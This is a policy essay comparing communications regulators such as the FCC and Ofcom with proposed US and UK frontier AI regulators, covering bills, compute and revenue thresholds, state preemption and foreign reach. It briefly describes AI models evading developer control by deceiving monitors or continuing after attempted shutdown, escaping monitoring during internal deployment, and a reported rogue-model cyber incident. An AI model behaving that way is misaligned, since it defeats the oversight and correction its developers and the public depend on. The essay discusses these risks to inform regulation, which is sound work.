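# Could a Regulator Modelled on Broadcasting or Telecoms Bodies Govern Frontier AI Risk, and What Mandate Would It Need?

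## Communications regulators, frontier AI risk and the proposals that compare them

A communications regulator is a public body that oversees broadcasting, telecoms or online services. In the United States that body is the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which Congress created in the Communications Act of 1934. Its British counterpart is the Office of Communications (Ofcom), which draws most of its powers from the Communications Act 2003 and the Online Safety Act 2023. A regulator's mandate is the set of duties, powers and limits that a statute gives it.

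Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and laws usually define them by the computing power used to train them. Many of the people who build them warn that they could contribute to a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage. As of December 2026, neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a national regulator with a statutory mandate to prevent such a catastrophe, and most proposals for such a regulator start from an existing agency. Communications regulators are an obvious starting point because they have spent decades supervising technical industries dominated by a few large firms.

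### What the FCC and Ofcom are for

Radio regulation began because two transmitters on the same frequency in the same area drown each other out, so someone has to decide who broadcasts where and at what power. After the Titanic sank, Congress passed the Radio Act of 1912, which required the secretary of commerce to issue licences but gave him almost no discretion over them. A federal appeals court ruled in 1923 that the secretary could not refuse a licence to a qualified applicant, and in 1926 another court found that he had no power to hold a station to its assigned frequency. Broadcasters responded by using whatever frequencies and power they liked, and almost 200 new stations went on the air between July 1926 and February 1927, according to the Supreme Court's later account in *NBC v. United States* (1943).

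Congress responded in 1927 by creating the Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse licenses. In 1934 it transferred that commission's work to the new FCC, along with the Interstate Commerce Commission's telephone and telegraph duties.

Telephones raised a different problem, because a second set of wires down the same street is expensive. A network owner therefore often has no competitor and can overcharge customers or shut rivals out. AT&T was that owner for most of the twentieth century. The 1934 Act required carriers to provide service on request at "just and reasonable" rates, and the FCC policed interstate charges. This regulation did not end the monopoly. A Justice Department antitrust case led to AT&T's break-up in 1984.

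The FCC also protects audiences. Because it allocates scarce public spectrum, Congress lets it attach conditions to broadcast licenses. The Communications Act requires it to license stations in the "public interest, convenience, and necessity" and forbids it to censor them. Within those limits, the FCC has enforced rules on indecency, airtime for political candidates and children's programming.

Ofcom does similar work with a wider reach. It replaced five bodies at the end of 2003, including the telecoms regulator Oftel and the Independent Television Commission. Its main duty is to further the interests of citizens and consumers, where appropriate by promoting competition. It manages spectrum and holds broadcasters to a code on harm, offence and impartiality. Its best-known intervention on networks came in 2005, when BT agreed to run its local lines at arm's length, through a division called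 Openreach, so that rival providers could use them on equal terms.

The Online Safety Act then extended Ofcom's remit to search engines and services where users can encounter content from other users. Providers must assess the risk of illegal material and of harm to children, and take proportionate steps against both. Ofcom has estimated that more than 100,000 services are in scope. The FCC has no comparable power over online platforms.

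That Act also changed the method of regulation. A broadcasting regulator can watch a programme and decide whether it broke the code, but nobody can do that for billions of posts, so Ofcom judges whether a firm's own system for finding and reducing risk is good enough. Several AI bills take a similar approach, in which the developer writes a safety framework and somebody outside the company checks it.

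### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from July, is the most detailed attempt to put catastrophic AI risk into federal law. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting the original training run, later fine-tuning and other substantial modification. The bill defines a risk as catastrophic if a developer's model could foreseeably and materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage.

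The harm must also happen in one of a few ways, which correspond to the three dangers that come up most often in the policy debate.

- **Weapons assistance.** A model gives someone help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available. The worry is less about single facts than about know-how. A patient expert adviser could carry a person with modest training past the steps at which such projects usually fail.
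- **Autonomous attack.** A model carries out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Loss of control.** A model evades the control of its developer or user, for instance by deceiving the people who monitor it or by continuing to act after they try to stop it.

The bill excludes cases where a model repeats information already available elsewhere in similar form, as well as lawful activity by the federal government. It also allows for risk that society chooses to bear, because it treats safeguards as adequate when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A regulator applying that standard would have to put a value on a small probability of a very large loss, which is harder than deciding whether two stations interfere with each other.

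Autonomous attack is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The bill followed an "unprecedented" cyber incident involving a rogue OpenAI model, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

The danger from frontier AI can begin well before release, which is when a communications lawyer would probably expect it to start. A finished model is a file of numerical parameters, called weights, and a thief who copies them has the model even if the company never sells it. Developers also use new models for their own work before or without releasing them, which is called internal deployment. A model used this way may have access to company code and computing clusters, so it could evade monitoring before any customer sees the product.

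Much of the work that developers give their internally deployed models is AI research. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), an annotated policy framework, points to early signs of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI speeds up the development of more AI. If that continues, the most capable model at any given time will usually be one that the public cannot use. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a July statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

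The FRONTIER Act shows how easily a law can miss internal use. A developer's duty to publish a report on a new model begins when it "deploys" the model, defined as making it available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company would not trigger that duty. To cover this gap, the Act would also require large developers to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months.

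### How the two fields differ

| | Broadcasting, telecoms and online services | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Source of harm | Interference, overcharging, network failure, harmful content | Weapons assistance, autonomous attack, loss of control |
| Number of regulated firms | Thousands of broadcasters and carriers; over 100,000 online services in the UK | A handful of leading developers |
| Speed of change | Mobile network generations last roughly a decade | Major new models arrive within months |
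| Reversibility | Often good: a station can go off air, a carrier can refund customers | Often poor: nobody can recall stolen or published weights |
| Who holds the expertise | Regulators, engineers, standards bodies and many firms | Mostly the developers themselves |

Some failures that communications regulators deal with cause irreversible harm. People die when emergency calls fail, and no regulator can undo what online abuse does to a child. But most communications failures are frequent and visible, so a regulator can learn from each one and tighten the rules. A frontier AI regulator's main task is to prevent catastrophes, so it cannot wait for the first one before tightening its rules.

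The small number of firms is the only row that plainly favours an AI regulator. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, described its targets as a "handful of companies" in a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A government could station an examiner inside every frontier developer for a modest sum, whereas Ofcom could never do so across 100,000 services. But having so few firms also makes the regulator dependent on them. If three or four companies employ most of the people who understand the technology, the regulator must hire from them and often take their word, which makes capture, the drift of a regulator towards serving the firms it regulates, more likely.

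In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy say that the scarcest resource is people who can test frontier capabilities in a scientifically valid way, and that this expertise has increasingly moved into the private sector. They also doubt that the tests are ready. Benchmarks saturate, results often come without a statement of uncertainty, and certifying a model means little if the developer changes it the next month. FCC engineers do not face these problems when they measure the field strength of a signal. Any AI regulator will have to act on weaker measurements than communications regulators are used to, and its mandate has to allow for that.

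The difference in the reversibility row is even greater for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The FCC can take a transmitter off the air, but once a developer has published weights, thousands of copies may exist on private machines in many countries, and an order against the developer does not remove them.

### The proposals and where they stand

The idea of licensing frontier AI predates the current bills. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI publicly advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, before the federal government turned against regulation and opposed the states' attempts to regulate. Opinion has shifted back towards regulation in 2026, partly because the government began to intervene without waiting for a statute.

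In June, US export controls forced Anthropic to take its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline temporarily, and OpenAI made major changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies considered the measures disproportionate to the risk. This account comes from 杨's *报道：美国考虑设立独立AI监管机构，对顶级AI模型进行安全审查*, an article for a Chinese financial news site that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported that by early July officials were also negotiating voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, which built on a June executive order.

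Complaints about those interventions helped produce the proposal with the most support from industry. On 14 July Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called for a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry-funded body that oversees US brokers under a government supervisor. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of doing business in the United States. Within days, Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body, which would answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan. 杨 adds that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceX praised Hassabis's version, and that nobody had yet settled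 what the government's version would test.

Other proposals look to nuclear regulation. Sunstein (2026), in *The AI Regulatory Commission*, opens with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, and leans towards a body structured like the first, a commission of about five members with a chair. It could investigate, demand reports, write rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. Sunstein is undecided on whether it should license models, which is the most distinctive thing a nuclear regulator does. The nuclear comparison is therefore mostly about the commission's structure, which the FCC shares.

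Bills in Congress take a different approach. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious frontier AI bills on 4 December. All three would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, but they differ on how much the regulator would do.

- **The revised FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. It relies on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the government licenses to assess a developer's risk controls. The July version puts an under secretary of commerce for AI security in charge.
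- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses such organisations but adds full licensing. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues regard as a formal version of what the administration already does.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would embed government evaluators in the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow.

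None of the three is equivalent to the FCC. Congress's choice of department is closer to the 1912 arrangement, in which the secretary of commerce handled radio, but the drafters propose to give the department the power to refuse permission, which the secretary lacked.

| Proposal | Regulator it copies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital-platform commissions | FCC | Senate bills of 2022 and 2023 lapsed without a floor vote |
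| Sunstein's AI Regulatory Commission | Chiefly the Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Outline in an essay, September 2026 |
| Representative Ro Khanna's proposal | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Not enacted |
| Hassabis and Google; the Treasury-backed plan | FINRA | Under White House review in July; not enacted |
| Legal scholar Stavros Gadinis's proposal | Accounting standards boards | Not adopted |
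| FRONTIER Act | None directly; an under secretary in the Commerce Department | July bill (H.R. 9925) not enacted; revised version published |
| MONITOR Act | None directly; a licensing regulator in the Commerce Department | Introduced, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | None directly; the Commerce Department, through CAISI | Discussion draft |
| Senator Maria Cantwell's six-point plan | No single model; federal standards with continuous independent testing | Framework published in October |
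| A UK statutory regulator | Ofcom is the nearest domestic precedent | Not established; the AI Security Institute tests models but does not regulate |

Senator Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed a plan that calls for enforceable federal standards and strict accountability for developers (Krishnan, 2026, *Sen. Cantwell Unveils Six-Point Plan to Govern Frontier AI*). The plan is firmer than the summer's voluntary talks, but as a framework it gives no agency any powers.

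All the American bills are short of time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. Democrats will control that Congress, which may help the stricter versions, but a president would still have to sign one.

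In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) proposes settling the design first. A bipartisan commission would report within six months on what the government's role should be, while embedded reviewers and government safety reviews would begin immediately.

Meanwhile, the executive branch is improvising. The Director of National Intelligence now chairs a White House Task Force for Super Intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

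### What makes a regulator credible

Whether a regulator is led by a commission or an under secretary does not by itself determine how strong it is. A more useful test of its credibility is whether it can learn of a danger in time, whether it may lawfully stop the activity, and whether developers expect it to do so. A regulator that has formal duties but fails any part of this test is symbolic.

A regulator needs to learn of a risk while it can still prevent harm. With a broadcaster, that might be after the first complaint, but with a frontier model it is almost certainly before the company starts using the model internally, and may be before training ends. Nguyen and colleagues write that outside evaluators now get access at a company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and one release at a time. A review that opens 30 days before release, as in the Hassabis plan, would be an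 improvement, but it could still come months after the company began using the model internally.

In 1926, the secretary of commerce knew exactly which stations were jumping frequencies but had no lawful power to stop them. CAISI is in a similar position. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which Baird points out builds consensus standards and is "not a regulatory entity". The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, for which the Office of Rep. Whitesides is campaigning, would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors. That would help CAISI learn of dangers in time, but monitoring alone would not stop them. The July FRONTIER Act is meant to provide both timely information and the power to stop dangerous activity. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart" that now comes with an emergency authority.

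The hardest thing to write into a statute is developers' belief that the regulator will use its powers. Developers base decisions worth billions of dollars on what they expect the regulator to do, and a power they think no official would dare to use won't change those decisions. The interventions of June 2026 showed that Washington would act against a model, but companies found them inconsistent and opaque. A developer that cannot tell which risks will bring an order has little reason to reduce the right ones. Political control can do similar damage. Officials at CAISI, now renamed, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). If companies conclude that lobbying the White House counts for more than test results, they will put their effort into lobbying.

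The three parts also have to take effect together, and under the SAFE AI Act, the strongest of the current bills, they would not. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. Until then, the secretary could lawfully stop a dangerous model but might have to learn of it from the company or the news.

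## Legal scope: which developers, models and places the regulator covers

A regulator's power to stop a model is of little use if the developer can persuade a court that the statute doesn't cover it. Such challenges are rare in radio, where almost anyone who transmits needs the regulator's permission and a transmitter is easy to find. The clearest example in communications law of how an unclear mandate affects a regulator is the FCC's dispute, lasting more than two decades, over which part of its statute applied to internet access.

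### Net neutrality and the cost of an unclear mandate

The Communications Act, as amended in 1996, divides services into two main classes. A telecommunications service carries a customer's messages unchanged, as a telephone line does. Its provider is a common carrier, and Title II of the Act lets the FCC regulate its charges and stop it from discriminating between customers. An information service stores, processes or retrieves information, and the FCC has much weaker powers over it. Congress did not specify which class home internet access belonged to. That left open whether the FCC could enforce net neutrality, the principle that an internet provider should not block, slow or charge extra for particular websites and apps.

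In 2002 the FCC classed cable internet as an information service. The Supreme Court let that stand in 2005 without deciding that it was the best reading of the Act, because *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The FCC then tried to protect net neutrality with the weaker powers that this classification left it. In 2008 it ordered Comcast to stop interfering with file-sharing traffic, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that it had no authority to do so. The FCC adopted formal rules later that year. In 2014 the same court struck out the most important ones because they treated internet providers as common carriers while the FCC still classed them as information service providers.

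In 2015 the FCC classified internet access as a telecommunications service. It reversed that decision in 2017, after a change of president, and restored the classification in April 2024, after another. The relevant words of the statute had not changed. The appeals court upheld the 2015 decision and most of the 2017 one because *Chevron* allowed both.

That ended in June 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, and they may find an agency's view persuasive but are not bound by it. On 2 January 2025 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, applied the new rule to the FCC's 2024 order. It held that internet providers offer an information service, so the FCC had no power to impose its net-neutrality rules.

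Before 2024, a vague mandate gave an agency room to act, though its rules might not outlast the administration. Now a vague mandate mainly helps companies that sue the agency. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still leave choices to a regulator, but the statute must clearly delegate them. Definitions in AI law will date quickly, so drafters need to specify who may change each one and in which direction.

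When the FCC withdrew its net-neutrality rules in 2017, it also tried to forbid states from adopting their own. A federal appeals court rejected that part of the order in 2019, reasoning that the FCC cannot preempt, or displace, state law in an area it has no power to regulate. California's net-neutrality law survived a challenge in 2022, so the state kept a protection that the FCC had dropped.

### The FCC's search for power over state AI laws

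The Trump administration has nonetheless looked to the FCC for a way around state AI laws. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration asked the FCC to evaluate whether those laws interfere with its work under the Communications Act, according to the FCC's *Carr Applauds President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025). That autumn, FCC chairman Brendan Carr suggested a legal basis for overriding them, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws*. Section 253 of the Act bars states from prohibiting anyone from providing a telecommunications service, whether outright or in effect, and section 332 has a similar rule for mobile services. If phone companies come to rely on AI, a state law that burdens AI might amount to such a prohibition.

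On 30 September 2025 the FCC raised this idea in two notices mostly about permits for building networks. The wired notice mentioned AI in a single sentence, according to the legal blog Regulatory Oversight. Agencies routinely invite comment on their own powers, but the wireless notice sought a basis for overriding state legislatures. It asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for the FCC's authority, as HWG LLP's *AI & Emerging Technologies Alert* (2025) noted.

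Few outsiders thought the FCC had authority to preempt state AI laws. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a group that campaigns for an open internet, wrote that the question "isn't even a close call". AI is not a telecommunications service, and neither is the broadband connection that carries it. Public Knowledge's *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* traces the problem to the net-neutrality fight. Republican commissioners had argued for years that internet access is an information service, and the Sixth Circuit agreed, so it falls outside section 253.

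State attorneys general objected to the theory's breadth. In a letter of 18 December, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC*, they wrote that the FCC could not plausibly claim such jurisdiction "unless it was prepared to regulate the entire economy". They may have had in mind the kinds of AI use listed in a filing from the California Attorney General, which include streaming recommendations, product rankings and healthcare diagnostics. In January, *Reply Comments* (2026), from California and 18 other states including Republican-led Tennessee, urged the FCC not to issue any preemptive ruling.

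Carr's theory might work in a narrow case. If a state banned phone companies from using AI to route calls, the FCC could probably intervene. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the FCC's view that a state rule can violate section 253 by materially inhibiting competition, even if it doesn't ban anything. But the state laws on frontier safety apply to companies that train very large models, and few of those companies are phone companies.

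In December 2025 the president also directed the FCC, in Executive Order 14365, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The FCC has 90 days to begin after the Commerce Department publishes a review of state laws, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). At a Senate hearing that month Carr promised to open a proceeding and to be "open-minded" about the result. Anna Gomez, the only Democratic commissioner, called the FCC's authority "very dubious" and said it had nothing to preempt without a comprehensive federal framework, according to FedScoop's *Brendan Carr says FCC will be 'open-minded' on Trump order* (2025).

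The FCC's inquiry into wired networks has since returned to its original subject, and none of the four proposals in *Build America* (2026), adopted in June, targets state AI laws. They would give states and cities 120 days to decide on permits, limit their fees, count payments in kind towards those limits and stop them from imposing extra requirements because a line also carries other services. Commissioner Gomez voted to seek comment, but in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* (2026) she doubted that the best reading of section 253 allows blanket rules even on these matters. She thinks it may only let the FCC strike down state requirements case by case.

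A Justice Department task force also exists solely to challenge state AI laws, and in July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's AI Act could give way to federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts as of late November as an executive order, a White House framework and the FTC's proposal. None of these is a statute or an FCC rule. If the FCC cannot use its present mandate to displace a state's AI law, it can hardly use it to supervise the companies that build frontier models. Supervising them would take a new statute that defines which companies it covers.

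### Thresholds for models and developers

The FRONTIER Act, a July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, classifies developers first by the size of their models and then by their finances. The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and include a developer's affiliates.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model it deploys; report serious incidents; obey emergency orders |
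| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development | Publish a safety framework; hire a yearly auditor; register; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development | Undergo continuing assessment by a licensed independent verification organisation |

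Computing power is a convenient test because a developer has to plan for it and can calculate it in advance. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and a large training run might achieve 40% of that. Reaching 10²⁶ operations would then take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. No company does that by accident, and nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous before the law applies. (The July text posted by Representative Trahan's office prints the figure as "10✖26", which is 260 operations if one takes it literally. The sponsors' summary makes the intended number clear.)

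The financial tests work less well, as three invented companies illustrate. Each has trained a model above the computing threshold. Aldgate sells a popular chatbot and has $30 billion in revenue and $60 billion in AI spending over three years, so it counts as very large. Brightwater sells a programming assistant to businesses and has $400 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending, so it counts as large. Corrie Labs has spent $2 billion of its investors' money on frontier training and sells nothing. It uses its model to do AI research and hopes to have a much more powerful one in a few years.

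Corrie falls outside the large tier because a developer must meet both financial tests, and it has no revenue. (The bill does not define gross revenue, so a court might have to decide whether interest on the investors' cash counts.) It therefore does not need a safety framework or an auditor, and does not have to register or report regularly to the government on the risks from internal use. It also has no model report to publish, because it releases nothing. The commerce secretary could still issue an emergency order against Corrie, but would probably learn that one was needed only if Corrie reported an incident or a whistleblower came forward.

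Safe Superintelligence is a real company like Corrie. OpenAI's former chief scientist co-founded it in 2024, and by the spring of 2025 it had raised about $3 billion without a product on sale. The requirement to have spent $1 billion already spares start-ups and universities, which is the usual reason for a revenue test. Any company that spends $2 billion on training can also afford an auditor. Dropping the revenue test for the large tier would close the gap at little cost to small organisations.

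The definition of an affiliate may leave another gap. American securities rules normally count both direct control and control through an intermediary, but the bill mentions only the second. A laboratory that a wealthy parent owns directly could therefore argue that the parent's revenue doesn't count. A judge might well reject that argument because it defeats the purpose of the clause, but after *Loper Bright* the judge would not defer to the regulator's reading.

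The bill's harm thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If criminals used a model to commit 2,000 separate frauds worth $1 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the threshold. That is a sensible boundary for a catastrophe regulator, because police and consumer agencies already deal with ordinary fraud. A slow series of cyberattacks on hospitals would be harder to classify, because the regulator would have to decide whether the attacks were one incident or many, and the bill contains no test for that.

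#### Changing the thresholds

A computing threshold becomes outdated because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate held, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model in two years with about 10²⁵ operations, and the law would no longer cover the new model. Developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer when someone uses it, which adds nothing to the training total, or train a small model on the outputs of a large one.

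The FRONTIER Act's under secretary could do little about any of this, because the bill allows that official to raise the computing and financial thresholds by regulation but not to lower them. Oddly, it also instructs the official to set them at the level that best captures dangerous models, taking account of more efficient algorithms, which are a reason to lower the thresholds. A review at least every two years would determine only whether an increase is warranted, so if a cheap and dangerous model appeared below the thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

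The sponsors reasonably worry that a regulator that could never raise the threshold would end up supervising many harmless models, because hundreds of companies will be able to afford 10²⁶ operations as chips get cheaper. A power to lower the threshold could also let an ambitious official extend the agency's reach far beyond what Congress intended. But Congress could limit that power by requiring published evidence that models below the threshold pose a catastrophic risk. Emergency orders already partly follow this approach, since an order against one frontier model would normally extend to later models trained substantially on its outputs.

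The EU's AI Act is more flexible. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider has to notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and can amend the threshold as technology changes. The lower threshold covers more models, including some that are now well behind the frontier, so the right to argue for an exception matters. But the Act's duties mostly concern models on the EU market, so a company like Corrie would probably fall outside them too.

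Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the law should cover developers based on their total spending on AI research rather than the computing power behind any one model. A company's security and its internal use of AI affect all its models, and a developer could not avoid a spending test by splitting a training run into pieces. But a spending test could miss an efficient newcomer. The FRONTIER Act uses both measures but requires a developer to meet every test in a tier, so a developer that fails just one is not covered by that tier. Covering developers that meet either the computing power test or the spending test would miss fewer of them.

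Britain's Online Safety Act also has tiers. Basic duties apply to every service in scope, and the largest services have extra ones. A social network enters the top category if it has a system for recommending content and more than 34 million British users, or more than 7 million if users can also forward or share content. Ministers set those numbers in regulations after advice from Ofcom, and can raise or lower them without a new Act of Parliament. Counting users makes sense for social networks because their users are what make them risky, but it would miss Corrie Labs, which has no users and whose model could be the most dangerous of the three.

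### Federal and state power

In the United States, the Communications Act of 1934 gave the FCC authority over interstate services and left most local telephone service to state commissions. A telephone exchange in Ohio could follow Ohio's rules without much effect on Texas. But a frontier AI developer usually releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting the rules for the country, and a state with no law still gets much of the benefit.

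States have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its computing threshold and its figures for deaths and damage are the same as the FRONTIER Act's, but its revenue test is $500 million a year. New York followed with the RAISE Act in December, and Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May 2026.

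OpenAI calls this sequence "reverse federalism". Its June blueprint for a federal framework, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, proposes that Congress adopt what the three state laws have in common and then preempt state laws that address the same frontier risks. States would keep control of subjects such as youth protection, electricity and AI education. The argument for a single rulebook is reasonable, because the worst dangers are national and three state agencies cannot each recruit the few people who understand them.

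Under the blueprint, states would give up their own frontier rules in exchange for a federal body, CAISI, that could learn of a danger but not stop it. CAISI would eventually evaluate the most capable models before public release, and approved outside assessors would periodically review internal use and progress towards AI that improves itself. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead without penalty. OpenAI has an obvious interest in facing one rulebook instead of several, though that doesn't make the proposal wrong.

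Congress has tried three versions of preemption this year. The first was in the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also contained rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and outside verification, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal frontier safety framework yet proposed but judged it net-negative because its preemption was so broad. It "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, told the Washington Examiner for *The pitfalls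 facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

In July the FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state laws to those covering catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws, protect children, regulate the people who use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Rep. Trahan's office said the narrower ban matched preemption to the functions the federal law takes over.

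Most of the bill's federal duties apply only to large developers, but its ban on state law protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model. A state could not require Corrie Labs to publish a safety framework, even though the federal law would not require one either. States also could not adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but the bill does not explain whether "new" means later than the Act or stricter than it. SB 53 might survive on only one of these readings. A state might be free to dictate a developer's safeguards but not to require a description of them, because safeguards themselves are not on the list of matters barred to states.

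Trahan's revision of 19 November instead calls for "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, also proposes a federal floor in its blueprint. Broadband Breakfast raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. A state might, for example, require incident reports within 24 hours instead of the bill's usual 72, but define an incident more narrowly. Developers and state officials would disagree about whether that law was more protective, and the dispute would go to court unless the statute named somebody to rule on it.

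Even with that problem, a floor seems the safer choice for a new regulator. The FCC reversed its net neutrality policy after a change of president, and Californians kept their protection only because the court would not let the FCC block state law. A frontier regulator in the Commerce Department could weaken just as quickly. Congress could reconsider a ceiling once the regulator had shown it could do the job, perhaps after a fixed number of years.

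### Developers in other countries

Communications regulators have usually overseen companies that have physical infrastructure, such as masts or cables, and need permission from the country they operate in. The Online Safety Act extended Ofcom's reach to foreign websites that have a significant number of British users, treat Britain as a target market, or present a material risk of significant harm to people there.

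The American message board 4chan became a test of how far that works in practice. Ofcom opened an investigation in June 2025 and asked the company for information, including its assessment of the risk of illegal content. 4chan did not cooperate, and in October Ofcom fined it £20,000, plus £100 for each day of delay. By then 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, claiming that the demands violated the First Amendment. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay the fine.

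The US government has sided with the companies in the wider argument. In August 2025 the FTC's chairman warned American technology firms that censoring Americans or weakening their privacy to satisfy foreign laws, including the Online Safety Act, could break US law. A company that complied with Ofcom to avoid a UK penalty could therefore face one in the US.

As a fallback, Ofcom can ask a British court to make payment companies and advertisers stop serving a site, or to make internet providers block it. Some foreign sites have blocked British visitors themselves, and Ofcom has closed several investigations as a result. For most online harms this is tolerable, because a British child who cannot open the page is safer. Blocking access would achieve much less against catastrophic risk. If Britain blocked a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, that person could use it in another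 country, and the block would not keep the resulting epidemic out of Britain.

Britain is nevertheless trying to extend its powers to AI developers abroad. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October 2026, and detailed regulations and an industry consultation are to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, explains that if an energy company or data centre in Britain relies on an AI model, the model and its developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. The government could then inspect the developer, wherever it is based, test its systems or require it to run tests, and impose sanctions if it refused.

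The critical-supplier route gives Britain more leverage than Ofcom had over 4chan, because a developer that sells to power companies has contracts and revenue in the country and probably wants to keep them. But the power depends on who the developer's customers are. It would not obviously reach a company that trained a dangerous model, used it internally and sold nothing to British infrastructure. An open-weight developer might come within the rules because a British data centre had downloaded its model, yet have no British business to lose.

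Smith opposes the clause, partly because the government introduced it so late that Parliament had little chance to examine it. Smith also objects that Britain has little leverage, because it has no general-purpose frontier developer of its own and depends on American and Chinese models. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the US. If inspections become a nuisance, a developer can release its models in Britain last. Britain would then have less access to tools that help it find security flaws, while facing much the same risk from the model.

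The clause also did not satisfy the MPs who have studied the subject most closely. A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed access to models, controls on internal deployment and a power to stop dangerous activity among the gaps in British law.

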